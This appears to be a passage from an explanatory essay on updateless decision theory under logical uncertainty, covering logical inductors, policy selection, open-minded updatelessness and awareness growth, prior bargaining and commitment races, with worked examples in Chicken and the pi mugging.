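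There is also no original prior to go back to. A Bayesian agent's beliefs are a prior combined with evidence, so in principle it can remove the evidence. Garrabrant noted in 2017 that a logical inductor's beliefs don't have this form. An agent that uses one can only go back to the prices of an earlier day, when the inductor had already done some thinking. If it goes back far enough, most statements have no price.

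### Two obstacles to deciding with an inductor

Garrabrant described two obstacles for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. The first is that the agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and chooses whichever has the higher value in its market. A trader with most of the market's money can place bets implying that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The agent then takes the $5, which voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

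The agent could expose the error by occasionally taking each option at random. But it would then learn only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Against a predictor, this can be very different from what happens when it takes the same option reliably.

The second obstacle is that the agent can't be updateless about its own computations. In Garrabrant's example, the agent can take 5 or 10 points, and it knows the value of a bit that a powerful predictor can't see. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 100 points, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 gets 5 points half the time and 110 the other half, averaging 57.5. But whichever bit the agent sees, taking the 10 gets it 5 more points than taking the 5. An updateful agent therefore learns to take the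 10 almost always, and averages about 10.

A Bayesian agent could solve this by choosing its policy from its prior for the bit. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same under logical uncertainty. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers whether solving the first obstacle would also solve the second. It offers a "somewhat plausible substitute" for updatelessness. This substitute requires a trustworthy account of what would have happened if the agent had used another strategy.

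Garrabrant also described logical updatelessness as a problem of delegation. In the standard examples, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it can choose a simple policy that its later selves follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't store a response to every possible combination of discoveries, since just 40 yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion possible combinations of answers. It must instead choose a program and hand control to a later self that is more capable and that it doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant considers this related to the problem people face when they try to direct an AI more powerful than themselves.

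### Choosing early and acting late

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way to hand over control, developing a two-stage idea from Demski's earlier post *Predictable Exploration*. Suppose an agent has to act on day 10,000. It first runs its inductor to a much earlier day, such as day 100, and uses that day's prices to estimate the value of each policy on a list. A policy is a program that takes a later day's prices as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments. It then runs the inductor to day 10,000, gives the program the new prices and takes the action it returns.

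This lets the agent use its later knowledge without using it to reconsider the policy. The list of policies has to grow slowly, because otherwise most of the early estimates could be very inaccurate, and the agent would tend to pick a policy whose value it had overestimated.

In the pi mugging, suppose the inductor can't settle the digit until day 1,000. On day 100, its price for "the digit is odd" is 50 cents, so paying is worth $450 and refusing is worth nothing. A policy of paying only if the digit is still unknown when Omega asks is also worth nothing, because the inductor will have settled the digit by day 10,000. So the agent chooses to pay, and on day 10,000 it hands over the $100 even though its prices now show that the digit is even. Demski concludes that this kind of agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to calculate.

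The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Suppose the transparent box always holds 5 points, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. The predictor thinks until day 1,000 and the agent until day 10,000. If the agent waits until day 10,000 to choose, it can work out what the predictor did, and taking both boxes then earns 5 more whether or not the opaque box is empty. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets 5. If the agent instead chooses a policy on day 100, the predictor can retrace the reasoning behind it. The agent's best policy is then to take only the opaque box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns almost 10.25 on average.

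Choosing early doesn't solve every problem. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski sketched a proof that the agent will eventually refuse to cross except when experimenting, no matter how slowly its early stage advances. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

### When to stop thinking

Day 100 was a convenient choice for the pi mugging. The table uses invented prices to show how the same inductor might treat the digit on other days.

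| Day on which the agent picks its policy | Price of "the digit is odd" | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No price yet for odd or even | Unknown | Arbitrary |
| 10 | 5 cents, because of a rich trader's mistake | −$45 | Refuse |
| 100 | 50 cents | $450 | Pay |
| 1,000 | 0 cents, because the digit is even | −$100 | Refuse |

An agent that chooses too early relies on what Demski calls "the chaos of a too-early market state", while one that chooses too late already knows what it needed to ignore. To find the right day, the agent would have to know when its price for the digit becomes sensible and when the inductor will settle the digit, and both days vary by question. Demski accepts that stopping earlier lets the agent pay for digits that are easier to calculate but also makes it take crazier possibilities seriously.

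Sometimes even committing on the first day may be too late. In another of his examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but runs it only if they predict from its code that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose to plant if it picks its policy before it can infer that it exists. But it may be able to infer this from the start if its builder gave it sensory data or axioms about itself.

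In Chicken, an agent can fall behind just by thinking, because it may learn its opponent's policy too soon. If the agent can read the other driver's program, what that program will do is a logical fact, like a digit of pi. On day 100, the agent might think there is a 5% chance that the driver is crazy, and commit to daring. If it instead waits until day 1,000 to commit, it might have worked out by then that this driver dares, in which case it will swerve.

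The agent's commitments therefore depend on the stopping point, as they depended on the prior in the earlier examples. An inductor's initial division of money among its traders is also arbitrary. This division matters less if the agent stops later, much as an ordinary prior matters less after more evidence. But the extra computation may also reveal the digit.

In Demski's proposal, the early stage advances as the agent faces later decisions, so the agent can eventually stop doing something it has come to regard as foolish. Suppose Omega plays the weekly version of the mugging with a digit that the inductor works out on day 50. If the agent picks its policy using the prices from one tenth of the way through its life so far, it will stop paying on day 500, after giving away $7,100. If it uses the prices from the day numbered by the square root of the current day, it will stop on day 2,500,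 after giving away $35,700.

Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how quickly the early stage should advance. One reader suggested adding further stages, with a very early state deciding how to use a slightly later one, and so on. Another replied that this protects the agent more from learning too much, but also gives more power to a state that makes silly decisions. This commenter thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent could stop at the right point only if it knew which information it wanted to use, and it could know that only if it had already thought for a long time or had been lucky in its prior.

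Demski is less certain. He would be surprised to find a principled way to choose the stopping point, but also surprised if there were nothing formal to say about it. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, he suggests that in the Newcomb problem there is quite likely a period when the agent has thought enough to trust the predictor's accuracy but not so much that the predictor can't follow it. But he doesn't think any one level of computing power gives the correct view of a decision problem.

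### What an agent gives up by learning

Soto, who worked with Demski on this problem, describes it as a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of updatelessness. Knowing a digit of pi might help the agent in other situations. If the agent knew it would only need the digit to answer a quiz show question, it could resolve to calculate the digit when asked and then forget it. But an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them. The same trade-off arises for every fact it might learn, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

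An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. *coherent care*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for updateless choice while leaving room for some forms of updatefulness. In some cases, the agent can learn more without losing any strategic advantage. Suppose Omega will either pay $2 or ask for $1, depending on a random bit, and the agent can first see a clue that predicts the bit correctly 75% of the time. Paying regardless of the clue earns 50 cents on average, while paying only when the clue is favourable earns 62.5 cents.

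This works only if Omega keeps the clue the same when it considers what the agent would have done if the bit had been different. If Omega changes the clue to match the bit, an agent that has seen a favourable clue and a favourable bit gets nothing, because it would have refused after an unfavourable clue. So an agent can safely use whatever Omega holds fixed, but it needs beliefs about Omega to know what that is.

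*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a recent formal approach to these difficulties, models the agent as uncertain about which program its universe is, including which policy the agent itself is running. This avoids asking what would have happened if the agent's program had returned a different output, a question the paper considers not yet mathematically well defined. The approach bears more on Garrabrant's first obstacle than on when to stop thinking. It relies on Bayesian inference, so the agent still needs a prior over programs.

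*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that can judge each policy by its expected reward in the worst of a set of possible environments. They choose whole policies, including in problems like Newcomb's, and revise their beliefs after each observation. If an agent applied this rule to the pi mugging and considered every probability of an odd digit from 30% to 70%, it would pay, because paying would be worth $230 in the worst case. If the range started at 5% instead, it would refuse, because paying would be worth −$45 in the worst case. The agent's designer would therefore have to choose a range instead of a single probability, and that choice could still decide the policy.

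Researchers are also still discussing the more basic question of how confident an agent should be in statements it has neither proved nor disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign "something like probabilities" to such statements.

### Learning without reconsidering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised a related approach called timeless decision theory, objects to the idea of an updateless agent that is afraid to learn. He argues that a rational agent should never need to remain ignorant unless another agent perversely accepts a loss to punish it for what it knows. For an updateless agent, learning just means responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted.

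Policy selection supports part of this reply. In the example above, the agent knows the digit by day 10,000 and pays anyway, so the knowledge does it no harm. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn new information, and says he exaggerated its fear of learning to simplify his explanation. He says the open question is how the agent's actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may answer it in conflicting ways.

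Logical uncertainty makes this problem harder. An agent can compare policies for a coin flip indefinitely without finding out how the coin landed, but when it is uncertain about a digit of pi, the computation that improves its estimates may also reveal the digit. In his reply, Yudkowsky explains how the agent can safely learn after it has chosen a policy, but not how much it should think before choosing. The agent can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, it has lost the strategic advantage. Otherwise, it must have settled the rule for deciding beforehand. A contributor to *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* writes that "eventually your prior needs to end", and thinks this happens long before the agent knows enough to commit to something forever.

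### Removing observations but keeping mathematics

One proposal, raised in discussion of Macé and colleagues' work, is for the agent to reconstruct an ur-prior that leaves out its observations but keeps its present logical knowledge. The agent could then choose a policy using its best mathematics, without having to trust an early, chaotic state.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the standard account of commitment races, doubts that this proposal solves the whole problem. An agent that followed it would pay Omega when the bet was on a coin, because it would ignore how the coin landed. If the bet was on a digit of pi that it had already calculated, it would use that knowledge and refuse to pay. In Chicken, it would likewise use whatever it had deduced about its opponent's program. Agents would still have a reason to commit before thinking too much about each other, even if observations could no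 longer hurt them.

Kokotajlo also questions whether the two kinds of evidence are distinct. Suppose one agent calculates the trillionth digit of pi and another reads it on a screen. If the second agent sets aside everything it has seen, it goes back to even odds and pays. The first agent refuses, although both know the same fact. The second agent might also be able to calculate the digit, and the proposal leaves open whether it should do so while reconstructing its prior.

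One defender replied that this difficulty affects every decision theory that relies on priors for logical facts, because nobody knows how to assign them. That fairly defends the proposal against its rivals, but an agent choosing a policy would still need those priors. Kokotajlo thinks that being updateless only about empirical facts would plausibly reduce the problem. This restriction would help most when an agent learns about its opponents mainly by observing them, and least when it can predict them from their code.

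### Postponing thoughts about adversaries

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could keep running its inductor but avoid thinking much, for now, about what hostile or exploitative agents might do. This would give it longer to learn about the world before committing. In effect, the agent would stop at different points for different subjects, so it might use the inductor's prices from day 10,000 for chemistry and from day 100 for the behaviour of other drivers.

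This seems the most useful of the three replies, because it is meant to delay only the thoughts likely to cause harm. Soto similarly suggests that an agent might notice that discoveries in certain areas are usually safe. He thinks such rules of thumb might work very well, but is unsure whether they would. Kokotajlo also says his idea may help, if agents are clever enough to adopt it before they stumble across too much information about each other.

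But subjects may be hard to separate. An agent that studies its own reasoning may learn how similar agents reason, and it may learn from general game theory what an opponent is likely to do. The digit of pi is not a fact about an adversary, so an agent might calculate it for an unrelated purpose and know too much by the time it meets Omega. To avoid this, it would have to foresee that someone might base a bet on that digit.

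A reader of Demski's post similarly suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and decide what to do as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise these problems or to respond sensibly. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts an agent should ignore and facts it should use, since the agent may want to use the same fact in one way and not in another.

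If the agent postpones thinking about adversaries, it must also choose its policy towards them using crude beliefs about how they behave. If on day 100 it gives a 5% chance that the next driver is crazy, it will commit to daring. If 15% of drivers are actually crazy, studying chemistry for another 9,900 days won't correct that estimate.

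## Revising the prior after committing

An agent that committed from a poor prior could later correct it. If it does this by updating on everything it has seen, it stops being updateless, and opponents can again gain by acting first. Macé and colleagues propose a narrower kind of revision, *open-minded updatelessness*. When the agent thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, it works out what prior it should have had at time 0 with that possibility included, and chooses its policy again from that prior. It still doesn't use ordinary evidence about which possibility is actual.

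### Awareness growth

*Awareness growth* means coming to conceive of a possibility to which one had never assigned a probability. For example, someone may discover halfway through a board game a rule they had never heard of. Until then they had no opinion about the rule, not even an uncertain one.

Updating can't produce this kind of change. Suppose Alice is certain that either a human or a computer is driving the car coming towards her. Updating only shifts probability between the two, however strangely the car moves, and their total stays at 1. If it then occurs to her that the car might be empty and rolling downhill, she needs a new prior over three possibilities, and the rules of updating don't determine it.

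She could have included a catch-all from the start, such as "something I haven't thought of". Clifton and his co-authors agree that she should, and that this might make her more careful about committing. But once she has thought of the empty car, she still has to decide whether to judge her commitments by her old prior or by a new one that includes it. Philosophers also disagree about whether catch-alls are legitimate. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the usual case against them fails and that orthodox Bayesianism handles awareness growth well.

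### Alice meets a driver she had not imagined

The model uses the game of Chicken from earlier, in which Alice faces either an ordinary predictor, who responds to her policy, or a crazy one, who dares whatever her policy is, possibly by mistake. Macé and his co-authors think the more realistic cases involve bargaining, where an opponent may have committed to a standard of fairness that Alice has never considered.

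Let *p* be Alice's prior for the crazy type. As before, always daring is worth −10 × *p*, and swerving whenever the other driver dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. Always daring seems certain to earn her 0, so she commits to it. Then the other driver dares. By her own beliefs this was impossible, since an ordinary predictor would have swerved, and the formula for updating would have her divide zero by zero. The model assumes that her surprise makes her think of crazy predictors. (She might instead suspect that the driver really swerved and her senses deceived her, which would give her no reason to swerve.)

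Alice's policy must now depend on what she is aware of as well as on what she sees. It has three entries:

| What Alice has seen | Types she is aware of | Always dare | Give way once aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other driver swerves | Ordinary | Dare | Dare |
| The other driver dares | Ordinary | Dare | Dare |
| The other driver dares | Ordinary and crazy | Dare | Swerve |

The middle row describes how Alice pictured the game beforehand. That situation never happens, because seeing the other driver dare makes her think of crazy predictors.

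The predictor is aware of both types throughout and foresees all three entries. If Alice would always dare, an ordinary predictor swerves, and she never learns that crazy predictors are possible. If she would swerve once aware of that possibility, an ordinary predictor dares. His daring makes her realise that he might be crazy, so she swerves.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A *closed-minded* agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its original policy. This isn't always possible, since a newly discovered rule might forbid the action the agent had planned. It would then need a substitute, such as the permitted policy closest to the old one.

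An *ex-ante optimal open-minded* agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0. It then follows the best policy by that prior, choosing among those that match what it has already done. ("Ex ante" means judged from beforehand.)

An *unexploitable open-minded* agent does the same unless this would let an opponent exploit it. In that case, it accepts only policies that it would have accepted before its awareness grew. Here, an opponent exploits an agent if the opponent's best strategy is to enlarge the agent's awareness and the agent's new policy then earns less against that opponent than its old one would have.

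Suppose Alice uses the principle of indifference, so that *p* becomes 1/2 when she thinks of crazy predictors. The three kinds of agent would then do as follows:

| Kind of agent | Payoff against an ordinary predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor | Average when *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex-ante optimal open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |

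The closed-minded and unexploitable agents behave alike here, but they differ when no opponent stands to gain. For example, if Alice realises that a bridge on her planned route home might be closed, she will change her route if she is unexploitable but not if she is closed-minded.

No policy in this game is both optimal and unexploitable when *p* is above 1/10. To avoid exploitation, Alice must keep daring after she has thought of crazy predictors. To be optimal by her revised prior, she must swerve. Swerving costs her 1 against each ordinary predictor and saves her 9 against each crazy one, so on average it gains her

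9 × *p* − (1 − *p*) = 10 × *p* − 1.

The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can tell an agent something that changes its policy in the opponent's favour, and the change hurts the agent against that opponent but helps it on average.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal agent. They argue that if Alice endorses her revised prior and wants the best policy under it, she has to accept that ordinary predictors will sometimes exploit her. This seems right for the game as they set it up. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, with the same prior of 1/2, she would also have swerved, and ordinary predictors would still have dared against her.

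An open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded later. Macé and his co-authors think it would want to only if open-mindedness took more computation or might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now, or if others would respond better to a closed-minded agent. For instance, others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

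### How much probability to give a new hypothesis

The choice between daring and swerving depends on *p*, which the model leaves open in each state of awareness. Macé and his co-authors favour giving the agent principles it can apply to any list of possibilities. For example, Alice might consider what evolutionary processes could have shaped her opponents and how often these would produce drivers who always dare.

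They would also like agents to revise their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors, though they say it isn't clear that such principles exist. One of them later explained that the original idea covered revision through philosophical reflection as well as awareness growth, which left room for an objective prior if one exists.

The best-known rule for awareness growth, reverse Bayesianism, comes from economics. It roughly requires an agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. Karni and Vierø (2013) derived it from axioms about how people's choices should change as their awareness grows. Suppose Alice's prior gives 60% to predictors who use cameras and 40% to predictors who read her program. If she then thinks of crazy drivers as a third possibility, the probabilities of the first two must stay in the ratio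 of three to two.

This rule doesn't settle whether she should dare, because revisions that preserve the ratio between the other two types can lead to either choice. She dares if crazy drivers get 5% and the other types get 57% and 38%, but she swerves if crazy drivers get 30% and the others get 42% and 28%.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is also wrong in some cases, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose Alice knows at time 0 that the other car is going fast, and concludes that its driver is four times as likely to be reckless as careful. She then realizes that the car might be an ambulance, which even a careful driver might drive fast. She should now think it more likely than before that the driver is careful, but reverse Bayesianism keeps the odds at four to one.

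Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general version of the rule and argues that no plausible restriction would repair it. She thinks we must consider the attitudes an agent is disposed to have towards propositions it isn't yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to her cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs to cover it. In the example, Alice might first work out that an ambulance would be one way for the driver to be careful, and only then assign it a probability.

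Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to awareness growth. An agent can at least expect its awareness to grow. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who assign a probability to discovering consequences they can't yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences. An agent that did the same might be slower to commit, but it would still need a way to set *p* when it made the discovery.

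### When open-minded beliefs converge on the truth

An agent that keeps adding hypotheses might never settle on the right one, even after thinking of it. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) studied when this happens for several versions of an earlier proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Macé and his co-authors borrowed the term "open-minded" from Wenmackers and Romeijn.

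New hypotheses cause no problem if only finitely many ever arrive. After the last one, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth among its hypotheses, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. The problem arises when there is an endless supply of false hypotheses made up to fit the past.

Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of 99.9%. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence that came up and now has a 90% chance of landing heads. The agent gives this new hypothesis the remaining 0.1%. But the new hypothesis assigns the observed sequence a probability of 1, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis assigns it about one in a million. When the agent updates on the tosses, the probability of the new hypothesis rises to about 99.9%, and the agent expects heads with a probability of about 90%.

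Further tosses will discredit the new hypothesis, but then another can take its place. Wenmackers and Romeijn have the agent take the prior for each new hypothesis out of a fixed reserve. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the agent's forecasts may still never converge. Even if each new hypothesis gets half as much prior as the one before, a proposer can make up for the smaller prior by waiting for more tosses.

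Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is for the agent to treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. The new hypothesis in the example then starts with a probability of 0.1% and can gain more only by predicting future tosses well. If the agent follows this rule and keeps a fixed reserve of prior, then once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that its forecasts of the whole future converge too, but haven't proved it.

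This guarantee concerns beliefs, which an updateless agent doesn't use to choose its policy, but Alice can still count old evidence twice. She thought of crazy predictors because a driver dared. If she then gives them a prior of 1/2 because that driver made them seem common, her prior depends on her observation, so she is updating. An ordinary predictor can produce this observation whenever he likes. To avoid this, she has to ask how common she should have expected crazy predictors to be before she saw anyone dare. That is hard to do honestly because seeing a driver dare gave her the idea.

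A fixed reserve could also protect her directly. If she had set aside 8% of her prior for all the drivers she hadn't thought of, no series of discoveries could raise *p* above 8%, so she would always dare, and ordinary predictors would gain nothing by daring at her. But she also couldn't respond if reflection convinced her that *p* should have been 50%.

### Letting evidence in late

Demski's remedies go further and eventually let ordinary evidence affect the policy. Under the condition that *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent always chooses updatelessly, but the beliefs it uses as its prior advance over time. At time *t*, it uses the beliefs it had at time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) increases without limit.

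For example, suppose an agent uses the beliefs it held 52 weeks ago, or its original prior during its first year. If it loses the toss in the single-toss weekly mugging, it pays a total of $5,200 over 52 weeks and then stops, because its year-old beliefs now include the result. Had it won, Omega would have paid it $10,000 for each of those weeks, or $520,000. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent's year-old beliefs never include the latest result, so it pays whenever it loses and earns an average of $4,950 a week.

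The same rule would eventually end Lizard World's influence on the agent, but it doesn't specify how long to wait. An agent with *f*(*t*) = *t* satisfies the condition and is fully updateful. Demski intends a slower rate, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn.

*Learning-UDT* is a stricter condition. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what it would become after successive updates. For each of these priors, including P₀, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to that prior.

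No agent can satisfy this condition in the weekly mugging with a single toss, because P₀ favours paying forever, while any beliefs that include the result favour refusing forever. An agent can satisfy it only if its prior limits how long, or how strongly, its actions in one possible world can affect another. The opponent in Demski's dialogue objects that this is advice to be deluded unless reality has the same limits, and Demski concedes that reality may not have them. He compares the restriction to assuming that an environment contains no deadly traps, as theorists often do when studying how agents learn by exploring. Whether any rich prior satisfies Learning-UDT without a change to the usual decision procedure is an open problem.

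The opponent also objects that an agent which plans to let evidence in later has a reason to rewrite itself as fully updateless now. In 2024, Demski answered that no theorem showed that even an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, which weakens that answer. Demski also gave an answer that doesn't depend on such a theorem, which is that an agent with a broad prior could notice, as he has, that it will fail to learn, and so have a reason to change.

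### Bargaining over a fairer prior

Another remedy leaves the agent updateless but changes the weights in its prior. This is the bargaining idea under which an agent paid Omega twice out of five times. In *Geometric UDT*, a follow-up from 2025, Demski turned it into a definite procedure:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, and treat each as a party to a negotiation.
2. Work out how much each would expect to get if the agent simply updated on its evidence. This is the fallback if the parties can't agree.
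3. Choose the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback.

No party has to accept less than it would get from an updateful agent. In the earlier example of puppies and rainbows, where both value systems also cared about the other possible world, the updateless AI filled both worlds with rainbows. This was worth 100 on average, but nothing if puppies were what mattered. Under the fallback, the AI makes whichever is valuable. This is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and any change that raises one value lowers the other. So the AI keeps to the fallback or does something just as good under both hypotheses. Protecting the puppy hypothesis therefore lowers the average from 100 to 95.

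If the bargaining procedure finds a policy that no party could improve on without harming another, that policy is the best one according to some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as distinct from the "honest" prior that describes the agent's beliefs. Bargaining can therefore revise the prior the agent acts on without changing what it believes.

The results depend on how the agent divides its prior. If "ordinary predictor" and "crazy predictor" are separate parties in Chicken, the crazy-predictor hypothesis vetoes any agreement to dare, and Alice swerves. Under a single hypothesis in which 5% of drivers are crazy, daring is worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she dares. Demski suggests weighting each party's gain by its probability, which he says makes the solution less dependent on the division. This weighting doesn't remove the veto here, because a party that gains nothing still reduces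 the product to zero.

Demski also notes that the method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. They can never both gain, so the product is always zero, even when a policy would benefit every other hypothesis. With a very broad set of hypotheses, every value system may have its opposite, and then no change benefits one hypothesis without harming another. He says this will commonly happen with machine learning, and suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" that is very likely to include human values.

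One commenter rejected the aim of the puppy example, arguing that if each hypothesis really doesn't care which world it is in, the AI should make rainbows everywhere because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people have true values they can't yet state, and that his procedure does better by those values whichever they turn out to be. This reply supports using the procedure for uncertainty about values. It is less persuasive when the hypotheses are about other drivers, since Alice wants to do well on average and has no reason to be fair to a hypothesis she considers unlikely.

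### The loss of strategic advantage

A reader of the original proposal objected that in Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice is more than 99.9% confident that she is committing first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and being able to change her mind can only hurt her. Soto raises a similar objection to Demski's version. He says that an agent that changes its prior after finding itself in a bad world is not being updateless and loses the strategic gains from not updating.

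Clifton and his co-authors answered that an open-minded Alice isn't giving up *expected* value, because she does what would have been best by the prior she now thinks she should have had. When she first commits, she is therefore deferring to a later self who has thought of more possibilities. They added that a "crazy" opponent needn't be irrational. He might have unusual preferences or have committed to a fairness principle she hadn't considered.

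The reader's own numbers support this answer. If Alice thinks of crazy predictors and decides that *p* should have been 1/1,000, always daring is still worth −0.01, which is far better than −1. She keeps daring, ordinary predictors foresee this and swerve, and she loses nothing by being open-minded. She loses to ordinary predictors only if she decides that *p* should have been above 1/10, and then being closed-minded would be worse for her on average. The reader's other objection, that she gives too much weight to crazy opponents, applies to her revised prior rather than to the act of revising.

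### Acting crazy on purpose

Kokotajlo objected that agents could manipulate one another's priors, which he thought would recreate the commitment race. If all agents keep revising their priors as they think of new possibilities, some will notice that they can influence the others by committing to strategies nobody had imagined. Once the others see such a strategy, they will include it in their priors, perhaps with a substantial probability, and then do what it rewards.

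Clifton and his co-authors replied that this is the exploitation they had already described, and that they don't see why it is objectionable, since a fully aware agent with the same prior would also have given way. Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which someone learns that an agent gives in to threats and so threatens it. They answered that open-mindedness at least lets agents keep thinking. An agent that would otherwise commit from a crude prior to avoid the dangers of further thought can safely consider more possibilities, because the prior it will ultimately act on is the one it has when it is more aware. They also argued that the only incentive this gives others is to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know at the start.

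That last claim holds only if the agent sets its new prior without regard to who raised the possibility or why. An ordinary predictor who dares gives Alice the useful information that some drivers might dare regardless, but no reason to think such drivers are common.

Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that an agent's reconstructed prior is harder to influence than its updated beliefs, but he doubts that this solves the whole problem and would like to see the argument worked out. The game of Chicken shows part of how the argument might work. Suppose Alice already knows about crazy predictors and has settled on a prior of 5%. If another driver dares, Alice's awareness doesn't grow, so her prior stays at 5% and she dares too. The other driver can change her prior by acting crazy only if she hasn't thought of that kind of craziness.

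But inventing new kinds may be easy. Under the principle of indifference, as in the earlier example, Alice dares if she distinguishes ten kinds of ordinary predictor and one kind of crazy driver. If an opponent makes her think of a second kind of crazy driver, the two kinds together get 2/12, or about 17%, and she swerves. An Alice with a fixed reserve of 8% would still dare. If half of all drivers were crazy, this Alice would crash into every crazy driver and average −5.

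## Whether an undetermined prior weakens or strengthens the race to commit

So far Alice has faced predictors, who respond to her policy, and crazy drivers, who ignore it. In a commitment race she faces Bob, another updateless agent, who is choosing a policy from his own prior and also wants to be the one others respond to. If nothing settles which priors they should use, updateless decision theory may give neither of them a clear reason to commit, and it may not stop their commitments from clashing.

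### What the argument for a race assumes

The argument that such agents will race makes six claims. The right-hand column shows what each one requires beyond updatelessness itself.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Each agent wants the other to give way, and a clash is worst for both | Only the payoffs |
| An agent can bind itself, and others will find out | A belief that rivals can check a commitment in time |
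| A rival that finds out will give way | A prior for how often rivals yield |
| Few rivals have already bound themselves | A prior for how often rivals are committed to daring |
| Waiting costs more in lost influence than it gains in knowledge | Both of those priors, and a belief about how rivals treat an agent that waits |
| Enough agents reason this way that some of their commitments clash | Facts about which priors agents really have |

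Only the claim about payoffs holds for every prior. When daring is better depends heavily on how the agent believes rivals treat an agent that waits. The strict predictors of earlier sections always dared against such an agent, so waiting was worth −1, and daring was better if fewer than 1 in 10 drivers were crazy. If rivals who aren't committed to daring swerve instead, waiting is worth −0.5 against them and −1 against committed rivals, and daring is better only if fewer than 1 in 19 rivals are committed.

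Rivals may also learn of each other's commitments too late. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the clash. They could try to avoid this by making each demand revocable if the other turns out to be incompatible. But each AI may keep its demand unconditional, reasoning that its rival would demand more if it knew the AI would back down.

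DiGiovanni counts a resolution to decide updatelessly as itself a commitment, so the same problem affects agents that make no other commitments. Elsewhere he questions whether rivals would believe such a resolution, because updateful choice works well in the vast majority of situations and is therefore the natural default. An agent that claims to have abandoned it may have trouble proving that it has.

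### Two agents that each ignore the other's choice

DiGiovanni argues that when two updateless agents meet, each avoids acting on what it knows about the other's demand, which puts them back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once. Let *s* be Alice's prior probability that Bob swerves. With the payoffs used throughout, daring is worth

−10 × (1 − *s*),

and swerving is worth

−0.5 × *s* − (1 − *s*).

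Daring is better when 9.5 × *s* is greater than 9, which means *s* must be above 18/19 (about 0.95), the threshold mentioned when the game was introduced.

Suppose Alice and Bob each put the probability that the other swerves at 0.97. Each expects −0.30 from daring and about −0.52 from swerving, so both dare and both get −10. Neither has made a mistake given its own prior. DiGiovanni argues that a policy can be the best one given what an agent believed when choosing it and still turn out badly for everyone. This is a reply to people who find it implausible, as many do, that very capable agents would end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off.

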